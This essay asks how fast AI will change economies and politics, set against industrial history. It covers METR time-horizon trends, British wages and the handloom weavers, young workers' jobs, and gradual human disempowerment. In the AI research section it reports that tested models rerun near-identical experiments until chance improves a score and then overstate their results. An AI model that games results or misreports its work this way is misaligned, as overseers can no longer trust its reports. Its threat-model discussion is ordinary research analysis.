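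Kapoor and colleagues' treatment of the delays seems new. They agree that if AI discovered many promising drugs, clinical trials would still take years, but they ask whether regulators could speed trials up, for instance by allowing more testing in computer simulations. On this view, institutions can shorten or lengthen the lag, so it need not be the forty years that electricity took. They also treat alignment as one part of a broad set of defences, and say resilience is the most neglected part and must become central.

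*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual early effects do not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. I think this is the right objection to raise, or at least the most useful one.

An AI system might rewrite a firm's software, plan its new workflow and train its staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. If AI can do this work, the slowest steps in the list above could speed up as the systems improve. Building a plant, running a trial and winning the trust of patients or a union would still take time.

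### Stock market booms and slow payoffs

Hanson expects AI to take decades to have a big economic impact, even though his growth model allowed for an economy that doubles every couple of weeks. He makes the case in Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where GPT stands for general purpose technology. Since 1900, he writes, enthusiasm for automation has risen and fallen with the American stock market in four cycles. Three of the booms ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the fourth to end soon. Hanson worked in AI during an earlier boom and says he believed the hype.

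Three crashes are not many to generalise from, and a crash mainly shows that investors paid too much, not when a technology starts to change the economy. For example, the fast American productivity growth that began in 1995 continued for about four years after the crash of 2000.

In a comment under the post, one reader argues from company valuations that investors were expecting something big, but not an industrial revolution squeezed into ten years. The reader put OpenAI at $300 billion and the other private AI companies at perhaps $200 billion together. These valuations are useful evidence of what investors believed at the time, but weaker evidence of AI's total effect, because a share price reflects the profits that owners expect to keep, and competition could pass most of the gains on to customers.

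The economist Andrew McAfee expects generative AI to spread faster than steam or electricity because people can get it over the internet and use it in plain language. Hanson replies that making money from AI takes much more than easy access and use, and that many firms have found it hard.

### How quickly people have taken up AI

McAfee is right about the first step. Bick, Blandin and Deming found in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that about 55% of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT. At a similar stage, about 20% used personal computers and about 30% used the internet.

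These figures count anyone who uses the technology at all. The same surveys found that workers used generative AI for less than 6% of their working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to an earlier round of the surveys for the same reason, and added that the comparison ignores cost. A family in 1984 had to spend well over a thousand dollars on a computer, but anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. AI spreads quickly in part because it runs on devices and networks that took decades to build.

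So the figures support a fast start, but they provide little evidence about reorganisation, which accounted for most of the delay with electricity. The wider economy looked fairly ordinary in the spring of 2026. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson's observations that GDP growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. This fits the slow view, but it also fits most versions of the fast view, since few people expected AI to transform the national accounts within four years of ChatGPT.

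### How quickly the systems are improving

There is much stronger evidence of rapid change in what AI can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon". It gives AI agents mostly software tasks and records how long skilled people take to complete each one. It then fits a curve to estimate the task length, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

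*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The trend depends somewhat on which years and tasks METR includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of about seven months for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. The newest figure, about 110 days, is between the last two, so progress is still fast but has not clearly sped up again. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less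 certain, and a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would not measure how many jobs AI can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and that a computer can score them. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that a computer cannot score. The human times also come from people who are new to the task, such as a new contractor, and a worker who knows the project would often be faster. When METR added tasks that require judgment, models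 did worse. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as in Google's. The exact multiples are somewhat uncertain because Naam had to convert scores on a different index into METR's hours. A gap in this direction is to be expected, given METR's own warnings.

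### Whether AI can speed up its own development

Automating AI research matters more here than automating most occupations, because it could speed up everything else about AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the researchers' paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips.

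GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. That gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated the results. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better, but still did not match the human method.

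This is a hard test, because Epoch AI picked a case where human researchers succeeded, and most human research ideas fail too. Still, the results show that the models could not yet be trusted to run a research project alone. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

AI can speed up research without doing all of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speedup. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic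 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If the estimate is roughly right, it shows a limit of the comparison with electricity. An AI developer makes the tool, employs the people who use it, and can change how they work within weeks, so it doesn't have to wait for thousands of other firms to rebuild their factories. AI could therefore spread slowly through the economy while improving faster and faster inside a few companies.

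### How long institutions have to respond

If AI takes twenty years to spread through ordinary work, governments can watch how it affects the first industries to adopt it, try policies and correct their mistakes. Strict rules written at the start would probably address the wrong problems, which is a good reason to prefer resilience and better data.

Lawmakers have much less time to make rules about what AI systems can do. A major law might take two years to pass and come into force. If the current trend held, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold in that time, so a law that names particular capabilities could be out of date before anyone enforces it.

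Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption, so their argument about jobs is no reason to worry less about misuse. For misuse, they rely instead on resilience and on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. But hospitals, banks and water companies have to adopt the defences, and organisations like these adopt new things slowly. Slower diffusion may therefore leave them exposed for longer.

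Kapoor and Narayanan partly allow for this. They oppose what they call extraordinary interventions, which restrict activity before any harm has occurred, burden companies that are not directly responsible for it, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. They are more open to testing models before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. They also warn that if governments neglect resilience now, they may later feel forced to impose restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective.

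Some preparations are worth making at either speed. Hanson suggests insurance that pays out if many people lose their jobs at once, which would cost little if that never happened. He also suggests increasing legal liability the closer a case comes to harm from self-improving AI, and tracking GDP growth and workforce participation for early signs of a large effect. Governments would still have to use whatever time they get. Britain industrialised slowly by any of these measures, yet real wages lagged behind output per worker for decades.

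## Who gained and who lost in the Industrial Revolution

According to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen named the earlier period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who published his account of Manchester's poor in 1845, around the time wages began to catch up.

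Workers fared worst from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63% a year but real wages did not grow. Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth. The share going to profits rose from about 20% to more than 40%.

If AI had the same effect, many people's wages would stall for most of their working lives while the economy grew. The likelihood of this depends on why wages stalled in Britain, and historians disagree even about how badly they stalled.

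### Why wages stalled

Allen's original explanation is a shortage of capital. The new technology needed mills and machinery, which were scarce at first, so their owners earned high returns, and the profit rate rose from about 10% to more than 20%. In Allen's model, only people with property save, so these profits paid for more mills and machinery. By the middle of the century, investment had caught up with the technology, and wages then rose in line with output.

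In the model, taxing profits in 1810 to raise wages would have helped workers at the time but slowed the investment that later raised their pay, unless the government invested some of the money itself.

Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, puts more weight on competition between factories and hand workers. Pay rose in the expanding trades and fell in the hand trades, so the average stayed flat. Lace is an extreme case. Around 1800, women made it at home on pillows, and plain net cost 100 shillings a square yard. By the 1850s, steam-powered machines had cut the price to sixpence, a two-hundredth as much. The men who ran the machines formed a union and earned high wages, but the women had lost their trade. Men forced out of other hand trades took up knitting stockings, which was easy to learn, and pushed down pay there too.

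The two explanations suggest different remedies. If everyone was waiting for investment to catch up, faster investment would have helped everyone. If some workers gained at once while others lost their livelihoods for good, the losers needed help sooner than general growth would have provided it.

The stall in real wages may also have been due less to technology and more to expensive food. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars raised food prices, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high until 1846. Allen suspects that these events were incidental, because his model reproduces the stall without them. That is some evidence for his view, but a model can fit the wage figures and still leave out an important cause.

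### How large the gap was

In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) repeated the comparison with newer estimates of output. From 1770 to 1840, output per worker rose by 43.9% and real earnings by 27.1%. The gap is much smaller than in the famous figures, but real earnings still grew by only about a third of a percent a year.

Estimates of the rise in real wages depend heavily on the choice of wage and price series. The 12% rise for 1780 to 1840 comes from the historian Charles Feinstein, but Crafts notes that Allen's own cost-of-living index gives 18%. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35%. Gregory Clark estimates 46.5%, which would mean there was no pause. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the last two estimates, and Allen rejects Clark's figures.

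Crafts also distinguishes how much workers could buy with their pay from how much that pay cost employers relative to the price of what Britain produced. A single wage index mixes the two. Suppose wages and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth halves. A worker who spends nearly everything on bread is hardly better off, but a mill owner has to sell twice as much cloth to pay the same wage.

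Between 1770 and 1840, British earnings rose by 39.8% when measured against the prices of everything the country produced, almost as much as output per worker. Labour's share of national income was 61% in 1770, 56% in 1800 and 59% in 1840, so Crafts finds no long decline. Profits took a larger share, mostly from landowners. Some of the gain also went abroad. By 1840, a given quantity of British exports bought only a little over half as many imports as in 1801, largely because cotton cloth had become cheaper.

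This is why Crafts rejects the period as a model for a technology that shifts income from workers to the owners of machines. I think the revised figures are good evidence against a large, lasting fall in labour's share, but weaker evidence that workers lived well.

### What the wage figures leave out

Wage figures cover only people who earn a wage, so a steady wage for the father could hide a fall in the family's income. Humphries and Schneider estimate that Britain may have needed more than 500,000 full-time hand spinners by 1750, which made spinning the largest manufacturing job in the country. Nearly all were women working at home, and they lost this work to the spinning mills. Britain never had mass unemployment among men in these decades, but many farm labourers' families lost the wife's earnings and ate potatoes and porridge instead of white bread and beef.

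Child labour distorts measures of family income in the other direction. More children born between 1791 and 1850 went out to work, especially in factories and mines. Counting their pay makes these families look better off than they probably felt.

Health improved very little. A Bank of England presentation shows that between the 1810s and the 1860s, life expectancy rose from 32.5 to 33 years in large towns and from 43.3 to 46.5 in the countryside, and also rose in London and small towns. Yet the average for England and Wales only went from 41.1 to 41.2 years, because people were moving to large towns, where life expectancy was more than ten years lower than in the countryside. In parts of Manchester, 7,095 people shared 33 toilets.

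### The handloom weavers

Historians disagree about average wages, but they agree that the handloom weavers were ruined. At first, spinning machines made the weavers prosperous. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work early in the eighteenth century, but only 300 by about 1795. Weavers still worked by hand, so the cheap yarn increased demand for their labor. Their pay rose from 75 old pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805, when £1 was worth 240 pence.

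Weavers' pay then fell to 99 pence by 1820 and 75 pence by 1830. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) quotes a parliamentary committee which found that a week's earnings bought an average of 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat around 1800, but only 103 pounds by 1818–25. Weavers also seem to have worked much longer hours for this lower pay by the 1830s, perhaps 14 to 16 a day.

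Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, gives the number of weavers and the share of cotton cloth that factories wove on power looms:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 100% |

Overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall in handloom weavers' pay. Weaving was easy to learn, and 56,000 more people took it up between 1806 and 1820, while pay was falling. Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for the collapse, but pay had already fallen by more than half when power looms wove only a tenth of the cloth. The power loom certainly ended any hope of recovery.

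Some weavers refused factory work because they valued their independence, but most did not have that choice. In 1820, cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving, many of them women and children, whom owners could pay less and control more easily. Handloom weavers made up about a tenth of Britain's male workforce. A boy who learned the trade at 15 in 1805 was 40 when pay fell back to its 1770 level, and he would have been 70 when the trade had nearly disappeared.

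In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He had good grounds for thinking so, since many displaced spinners had found work in weaving. Two years later he changed his mind and added a chapter to his main book saying that machinery could harm workers.

### How Parliament responded

Weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage, and the House of Commons refused in 1808. From 1811, textile workers who called themselves Luddites smashed machines in the Midlands and the north. They were skilled men, and most objected to employers using machinery to replace them with cheaper workers, not to machinery itself. The law banned them from forming unions, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm called their tactic "collective bargaining by riot". Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent thousands of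 soldiers, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged seventeen men at York.

In August 1819, about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform. Cavalry charged the crowd and killed up to 18 of them, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* describes harsher repression in the short run and reform later. The main changes came over more than sixty years:

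- **1824:** Parliament repealed the ban on unions, but restricted them again a year later.
- **1832:** Manchester and other industrial towns got seats in Parliament. Most working men still could not vote.
- **1833:** The Factory Act barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, and created inspectors to enforce the rule.
- **1846:** Parliament repealed the Corn Laws.
- **1847:** A new Factory Act limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day.
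- **1867 and 1884:** Parliament gave the vote to many working men in the towns, and then in the countryside.
- **1871:** Unions gained secure legal status.
- **1880:** School became compulsory up to the age of ten in England and Wales.

Extending the vote did little for workers until they could vote themselves. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and most of those who gained the vote that year were middle class. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that factory owners were more directly opposed to workers' interests than the landed aristocracy had been. In 1834, the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher.

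### Whether politics raised wages

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that rising productivity helps workers only if two conditions are met. First, technology has to raise what an additional worker is worth to an employer, which is different from raising output per worker. Suppose ten weavers make 100 pieces of cloth a week, and power looms then allow two people to make the same 100. Output per worker has risen fivefold, but if the mill cannot sell more cloth, it has no reason to hire a third person. Pay rises when new kinds of work appear, as they did with the railways and heavy industry. Second, workers need enough power, through the vote and unions, to claim a share of the gains.

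They also argue that people chose how to use the new machinery. In spinning, the first jennies were small enough for a cottage, while the water frame needed a factory. Cotton spinners complained to Parliament in 1780 that the jennies belonged to the poor and the patent machines to the rich. But factory spinning became so much cheaper that cottage spinners could hardly have stayed in business without a ban on it. The argument that people had a choice is stronger for working conditions, because mills went on making cloth after the law shortened the working day, so the longer hours had never been necessary.

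Economic historians broadly agree that real wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s. That was about thirty years before most urban working men could vote or unions had a secure legal position, and forty years before compulsory schooling, so these political reforms cannot have started the rise. A simpler explanation is that output per worker was growing faster, which left more to share. Crafts estimates that this growth rose from about 0.3% a year before 1830 to about 0.9% over the next thirty years.

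Politics could have mattered more after 1860. By Allen's figures, output per worker grew by 1.03% a year from 1860 to 1900, and real wages by 1.61%. If wages had only kept pace with output, they would have risen by about half over those forty years, but they rose by nearly 90%. Unions and working-class voters may have won part of the difference, though cheap American grain also increased what wages could buy after 1870. Productivity could therefore account for more than half of the rise, provided that wages would have kept pace with output even without political pressure. Acemoglu and Johnson doubt that they would have, and their best evidence is the period from 1800 to 1830.

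Optimists reply that slow wage growth was an achievement. British population growth rose from about 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% over the next fifty years. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, calculates that in the earlier economy, so many extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Real wages instead rose by about 12%, so Crafts suggests that their slow growth may have been a good outcome. There were also new jobs, and the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

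I think the optimists are mostly right about the average worker, and Acemoglu and Johnson are mostly right about the weavers. Crafts accepts that mechanisation was "devastating" for some workers. Productivity growth would probably have raised most people's wages eventually, but only Parliament could have compensated a weaver who was 50 in 1830.

Compensating the weavers might not have cost very much. Bringing all 240,000 of them back up to 240 pence a week in 1820 would have taken about £7 million a year. Crafts cites an estimate of £310 million for national output in 1830, so this would have been very roughly 2% of output. Payments to help weavers leave would have made more sense than a subsidy for weaving, which would have drawn more people into a declining trade. Parliament abolished the income tax in 1816 and did not bring it back until 1842, so for most of the period it had no direct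 way to tax the mill owners' growing profits.

### Young workers in 2026

Widespread job losses have not appeared so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI.

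Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. That gap was 15% a year earlier, and there was no similar gap among experienced workers. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it more as an aid.

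Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Their 2026 paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, adds that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method used. However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms. The Stanford institute SIEPR reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, so AI probably does not explain the whole effect.

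The French evidence is similar and no more conclusive. INSEE (2026), the national statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming fell over the previous two years, even though the industry's output rose. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that economists cannot yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. It also warns that some firms blame AI for redundancies that have other causes.

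The weavers' pay collapsed while their numbers were still growing, because anyone with a loom could join the trade. In the American data, the pattern is almost the reverse, since base pay has hardly changed and firms are hiring fewer beginners. People who already have jobs are fairly safe so far. The harm falls on those trying to get one, so a study of wages alone would miss it.

Consumers may also gain less than they did from cheap cotton. In an early 2026 Banque de France survey reported by Genre and Parpais, some 7,000 firms expected higher productivity and slightly fewer jobs over the next three years, but no significant fall in their prices. If they are right, most of the gain would go to owners and the remaining staff. But competition may force the firms to cut prices, as it forced many early cotton manufacturers to do.

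### What this precedent implies for priorities

The power loom worked as its owners intended, but it ruined handloom weavers. If AI resembles this case, technical alignment could succeed completely and still leave many people worse off. Much of the harm and benefit would then depend on law and the distribution of income, which is a good reason to put more effort into structural and political work.

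Governments are much better equipped for that work than they were in 1820. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) argues that they now have the means to influence how technology develops, if they have the political will. Scholars it cites recommend developing AI that creates work for people, for example in education and health care, where tailoring lessons and treatment to each person could require more staff. Companies now make most of these choices, with little concern for the wider economy.

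Rich countries already have income taxes, welfare payments and public schooling, so workers should not have to wait sixty years for them again. But workers still need enough political power to defend these policies, and in the nineteenth century that power came partly from employers' need for their labour. The existing programmes may also be aimed at the wrong people. Unemployment insurance, for example, usually goes to people who have lost a job, so it would miss many of the young people who never got one.

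## What happens to political power if workers are no longer needed

Workers in nineteenth-century Britain won better conditions partly because mill owners needed their labour and governments needed their taxes and sometimes their military service. If AI systems did nearly all the work, most people would have much less to withhold. This is the main reason to doubt that ordinary people would eventually share in the gains from AI, as British workers did in the gains from industrialisation after Engels' pause.

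### What labour, taxes and military service gave people

Workers gained power from being able to withhold their labour. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* points out that they could more easily form unions and strike together once industrialisation had brought large numbers of them into cities. But the power of a strike depends on the losses it causes. If every worker in a country walked out and output fell by only 2%, employers could wait for the strike to end.

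Taxes gave governments a reason to care how productive people were. A state that relies on taxes from wages and ordinary businesses collects more when its citizens are healthy and educated, so schools and roads partly pay for themselves. Individual taxpayers could rarely use this dependence as a threat, but it made the government's interests overlap with theirs.

Military service gave men a claim to the vote. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and endogenous democracy*, note that many countries extended the vote during or just after major wars. They argue that the mass armies of the period after the French Revolution fought well only if the conscripts were willing, so rulers had to give them a reason to fight. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, compared many countries since the Napoleonic Wars and found that conscription made men more likely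 to gain the vote, though the relationship was more complicated than people usually think. Britain did not conscript men into its army until 1916, so conscription cannot explain the reforms of 1832, 1867 and 1884. It is a much better explanation for the reform of 1918, when Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men.

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) instead attributes the earlier reforms to the elite's fear of revolution. In the paper's model, the elite can calm the poor majority by paying them or by giving them the vote. But the poor are seldom organised enough to revolt. If they can do it in only one year out of twenty, the elite can pay them that year and stop for the next nineteen, and the poor know this. The vote is a more believable offer because it lets the poor set taxes even after the threat of revolt has passed.

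Oddly, the model implies that a working class that can nearly always revolt may get money instead of the vote, because the constant threat forces the elite to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) adds that Bismarck introduced social insurance there while banning that party. It also cites Aidt and Jensen's finding that extensions of the vote across Europe between 1820 and 1938 tracked signs of a possible revolution.

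Taxes rose from about 8% of Britain's national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927, though the First World War must account for some of the rise. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and middle-class pressure probably also helped extend the vote, especially to women.

People can threaten to revolt even when nobody needs their work, so unemployment alone would not take away this power. But AI could weaken it by doing surveillance that used to require many police officers and informants, any of whom could refuse. By 2019, at least 75 of the 176 countries in a Carnegie index were using AI for surveillance. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* extends the argument to armies of autonomous weapons but treats this as more speculative, because such armies would still need people to supply and maintain them.

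### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.

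Firms pay workers because they need their work, and workers spend their wages, so firms make what workers want. Once AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink and more of the spending comes from the owners of AI and from firms buying from one another, so production shifts toward what those buyers want. No firm has to intend this, and a firm that keeps its staff out of loyalty may lose its customers to competitors that replace theirs with AI.

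Something similar could happen to culture. People have always had to make and pass on ideas themselves, and beliefs that left a group too poor or too small to survive tended to disappear with it. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and do the work that keeps everyone alive, ideas that are bad for people can spread much further.

The state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If it collects most of its money from AI companies and uses AI for administration and defence, it needs fewer of all three. Politicians may ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and may come to see human decisions as slow or even a security risk. Elections could continue while elected politicians make fewer and fewer decisions.

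Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. People with less money have less influence over politicians, so politicians have less reason to protect those people's incomes. If people also learn from their culture to see handing decisions to AI as progress, few will object.

This could begin well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI. If those teams win on efficiency but their work reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from what people want even while people still do some of it.

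Kulveit and colleagues describe incentives that could reduce human influence, but they have not measured a decline. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that their argument also assumes institutions serve people well enough today to correct their own mistakes. If institutions do not, people have less influence to lose but also fewer ways to defend it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay of rough notes, contains the most detailed criticism. The critic agrees that most people could lose power but does not see why everyone would. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. Truthful AI systems would warn them if they were losing control, and a group that small could probably agree on a response. The critic therefore expects power to end up with a small elite, and guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times as likely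 as everyone losing power to well-aligned systems.

Kulveit's reply, *Also very rough response*, points out that people can keep formal power after losing real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has little say over them. Another commenter answers that kings did not lose power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. This history supports the commenter's objection, because it suggests that rulers notice when they are losing power and fight back. But former office workers would have no power whether or not rulers kept theirs.

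### The intelligence curse and the oil states

Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) makes a similar argument about money. Countries that depend on oil or minerals often grow more slowly and have more poverty than those with varied economies, which economists call the resource curse. One reason is that a government with oil does not need productive citizens to pay its bills. Drago and Laine expect that governments and companies with AI will likewise not need productive people, and call this the intelligence curse. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

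How a government treats people does not depend on oil money alone. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was under an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109 and most people there remained in abject poverty. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, but these figures suggest otherwise.

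The political scientists Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the danger each ruler faced. Rulers who feared a revolt, as Oman's did, built welfare states, much as Bismarck had. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would sway rulers for long with advanced AI, since rulers could spot nearly every threat early and use cheap drones against an uprising.

Masi and Ricciuti, whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. Before it found oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per person. Research on 3,800 African districts, cited in *Margin Play* (2026), also found that resource wealth does more good where institutions are stronger. These findings are encouraging for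 AI, because many of the countries that use it most already have elections and independent courts. Drago and Laine are more pessimistic, because few states are as well run as Norway and democracy has been declining worldwide for years.

Norway is only a partial test, though, because about 70% of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and most Norwegian adults work, pay tax and can strike. Its history shows that a democracy can share a windfall while it still needs its people. No oil state has managed without workers altogether, since even the least democratic ones needed soldiers and officials.

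Unlike oil, AI also does not run out. Saudi Arabia is trying to build up other industries partly because it expects demand for oil to fall, and a government funded by AI would have less reason to diversify. But oil is profitable because it is scarce, and AI may not be scarce. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that AI companies will earn large, lasting profits, but notes that the leading developers lose money today and that competition could erode those profits. Cheap AI would weaken the comparison with oil, but workers could still lose their wages to it, even if no company or government earned a windfall to share with them.

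### Why solving technical alignment would not be enough

Like the power loom, an AI system could work exactly as its owner intends and still harm other people, in this case by taking away their influence. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, said in an interview recorded in August 2025 that people could lose control of the future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. He put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70% to 80%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats alignment as Phase 1. In Phase 2, people would have to stay in charge while AI became better than them at nearly everything.

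Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives a bargaining model that makes the problem more exact. The model mainly concerns bargaining between humans and AI, but if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it. Suppose those controllers care nothing for anyone else and have nothing to fear from them. A deal can then leave everyone else better off than before AI only if:

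1 − θ > x

Here θ is the fraction of output that the controllers can still produce without other people, and x is the share of resources that those people need to live as well as they did before AI. If the controllers would lose 30% of their output without other people (θ = 0.7), they will give up at most 30% of the resources, so people who need 20% (x = 0.2) can get it. If AI improves and the loss falls to 10% (θ = 0.9), they can't. Growth lowers x, because people can live as well on a smaller share of a bigger economy, but once the controllers need nobody, they gain nothing by giving up even that smaller share.

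If bargaining broke down, people could also harm the controllers, for instance by revolting, and most people in power care at least a little about others. The formula leaves out both factors, so it describes the worst case. Mohseni also shows that being needed helps a group only if nobody can undercut it. A union protected the men who ran lace machines from being undercut, but the handloom weavers had no such protection.

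The most hopeful reply is that AI could work for ordinary people too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. Such a system could read every bill, explain who would gain from it and help thousands of people agree on a demand, which would make organising much easier. Kulveit answers that a government's AI systems will serve the government as an institution, and officials may end up approving whatever those systems recommend. If the systems obeyed the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship.

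A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* was unsure what the two sides disagree about. It may be whether everyone would get a faithful AI, or whether having one would be enough. Subsidies or public provision could help more people get one. A faithful AI would probably not be enough by itself, because it can help people use the power they have but cannot make a government need them. It would help most while their votes and labour still counted.

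### Whether jobs, shares and votes would protect people

Some economists doubt that AI would make workers unnecessary, citing comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system can write ten reports or cook twenty meals in an hour, and a person can write one report or cook five meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up half a report for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up a fifth of one. If there is not enough AI to do everything, it makes sense to leave the cooking to the person. The economics writer Noah Smith argues on these grounds that most people may still have well-paid jobs. Mohseni notes that Smith makes an exception for a world where energy can be turned into more computing, because starving people to make more AI could then be profitable.

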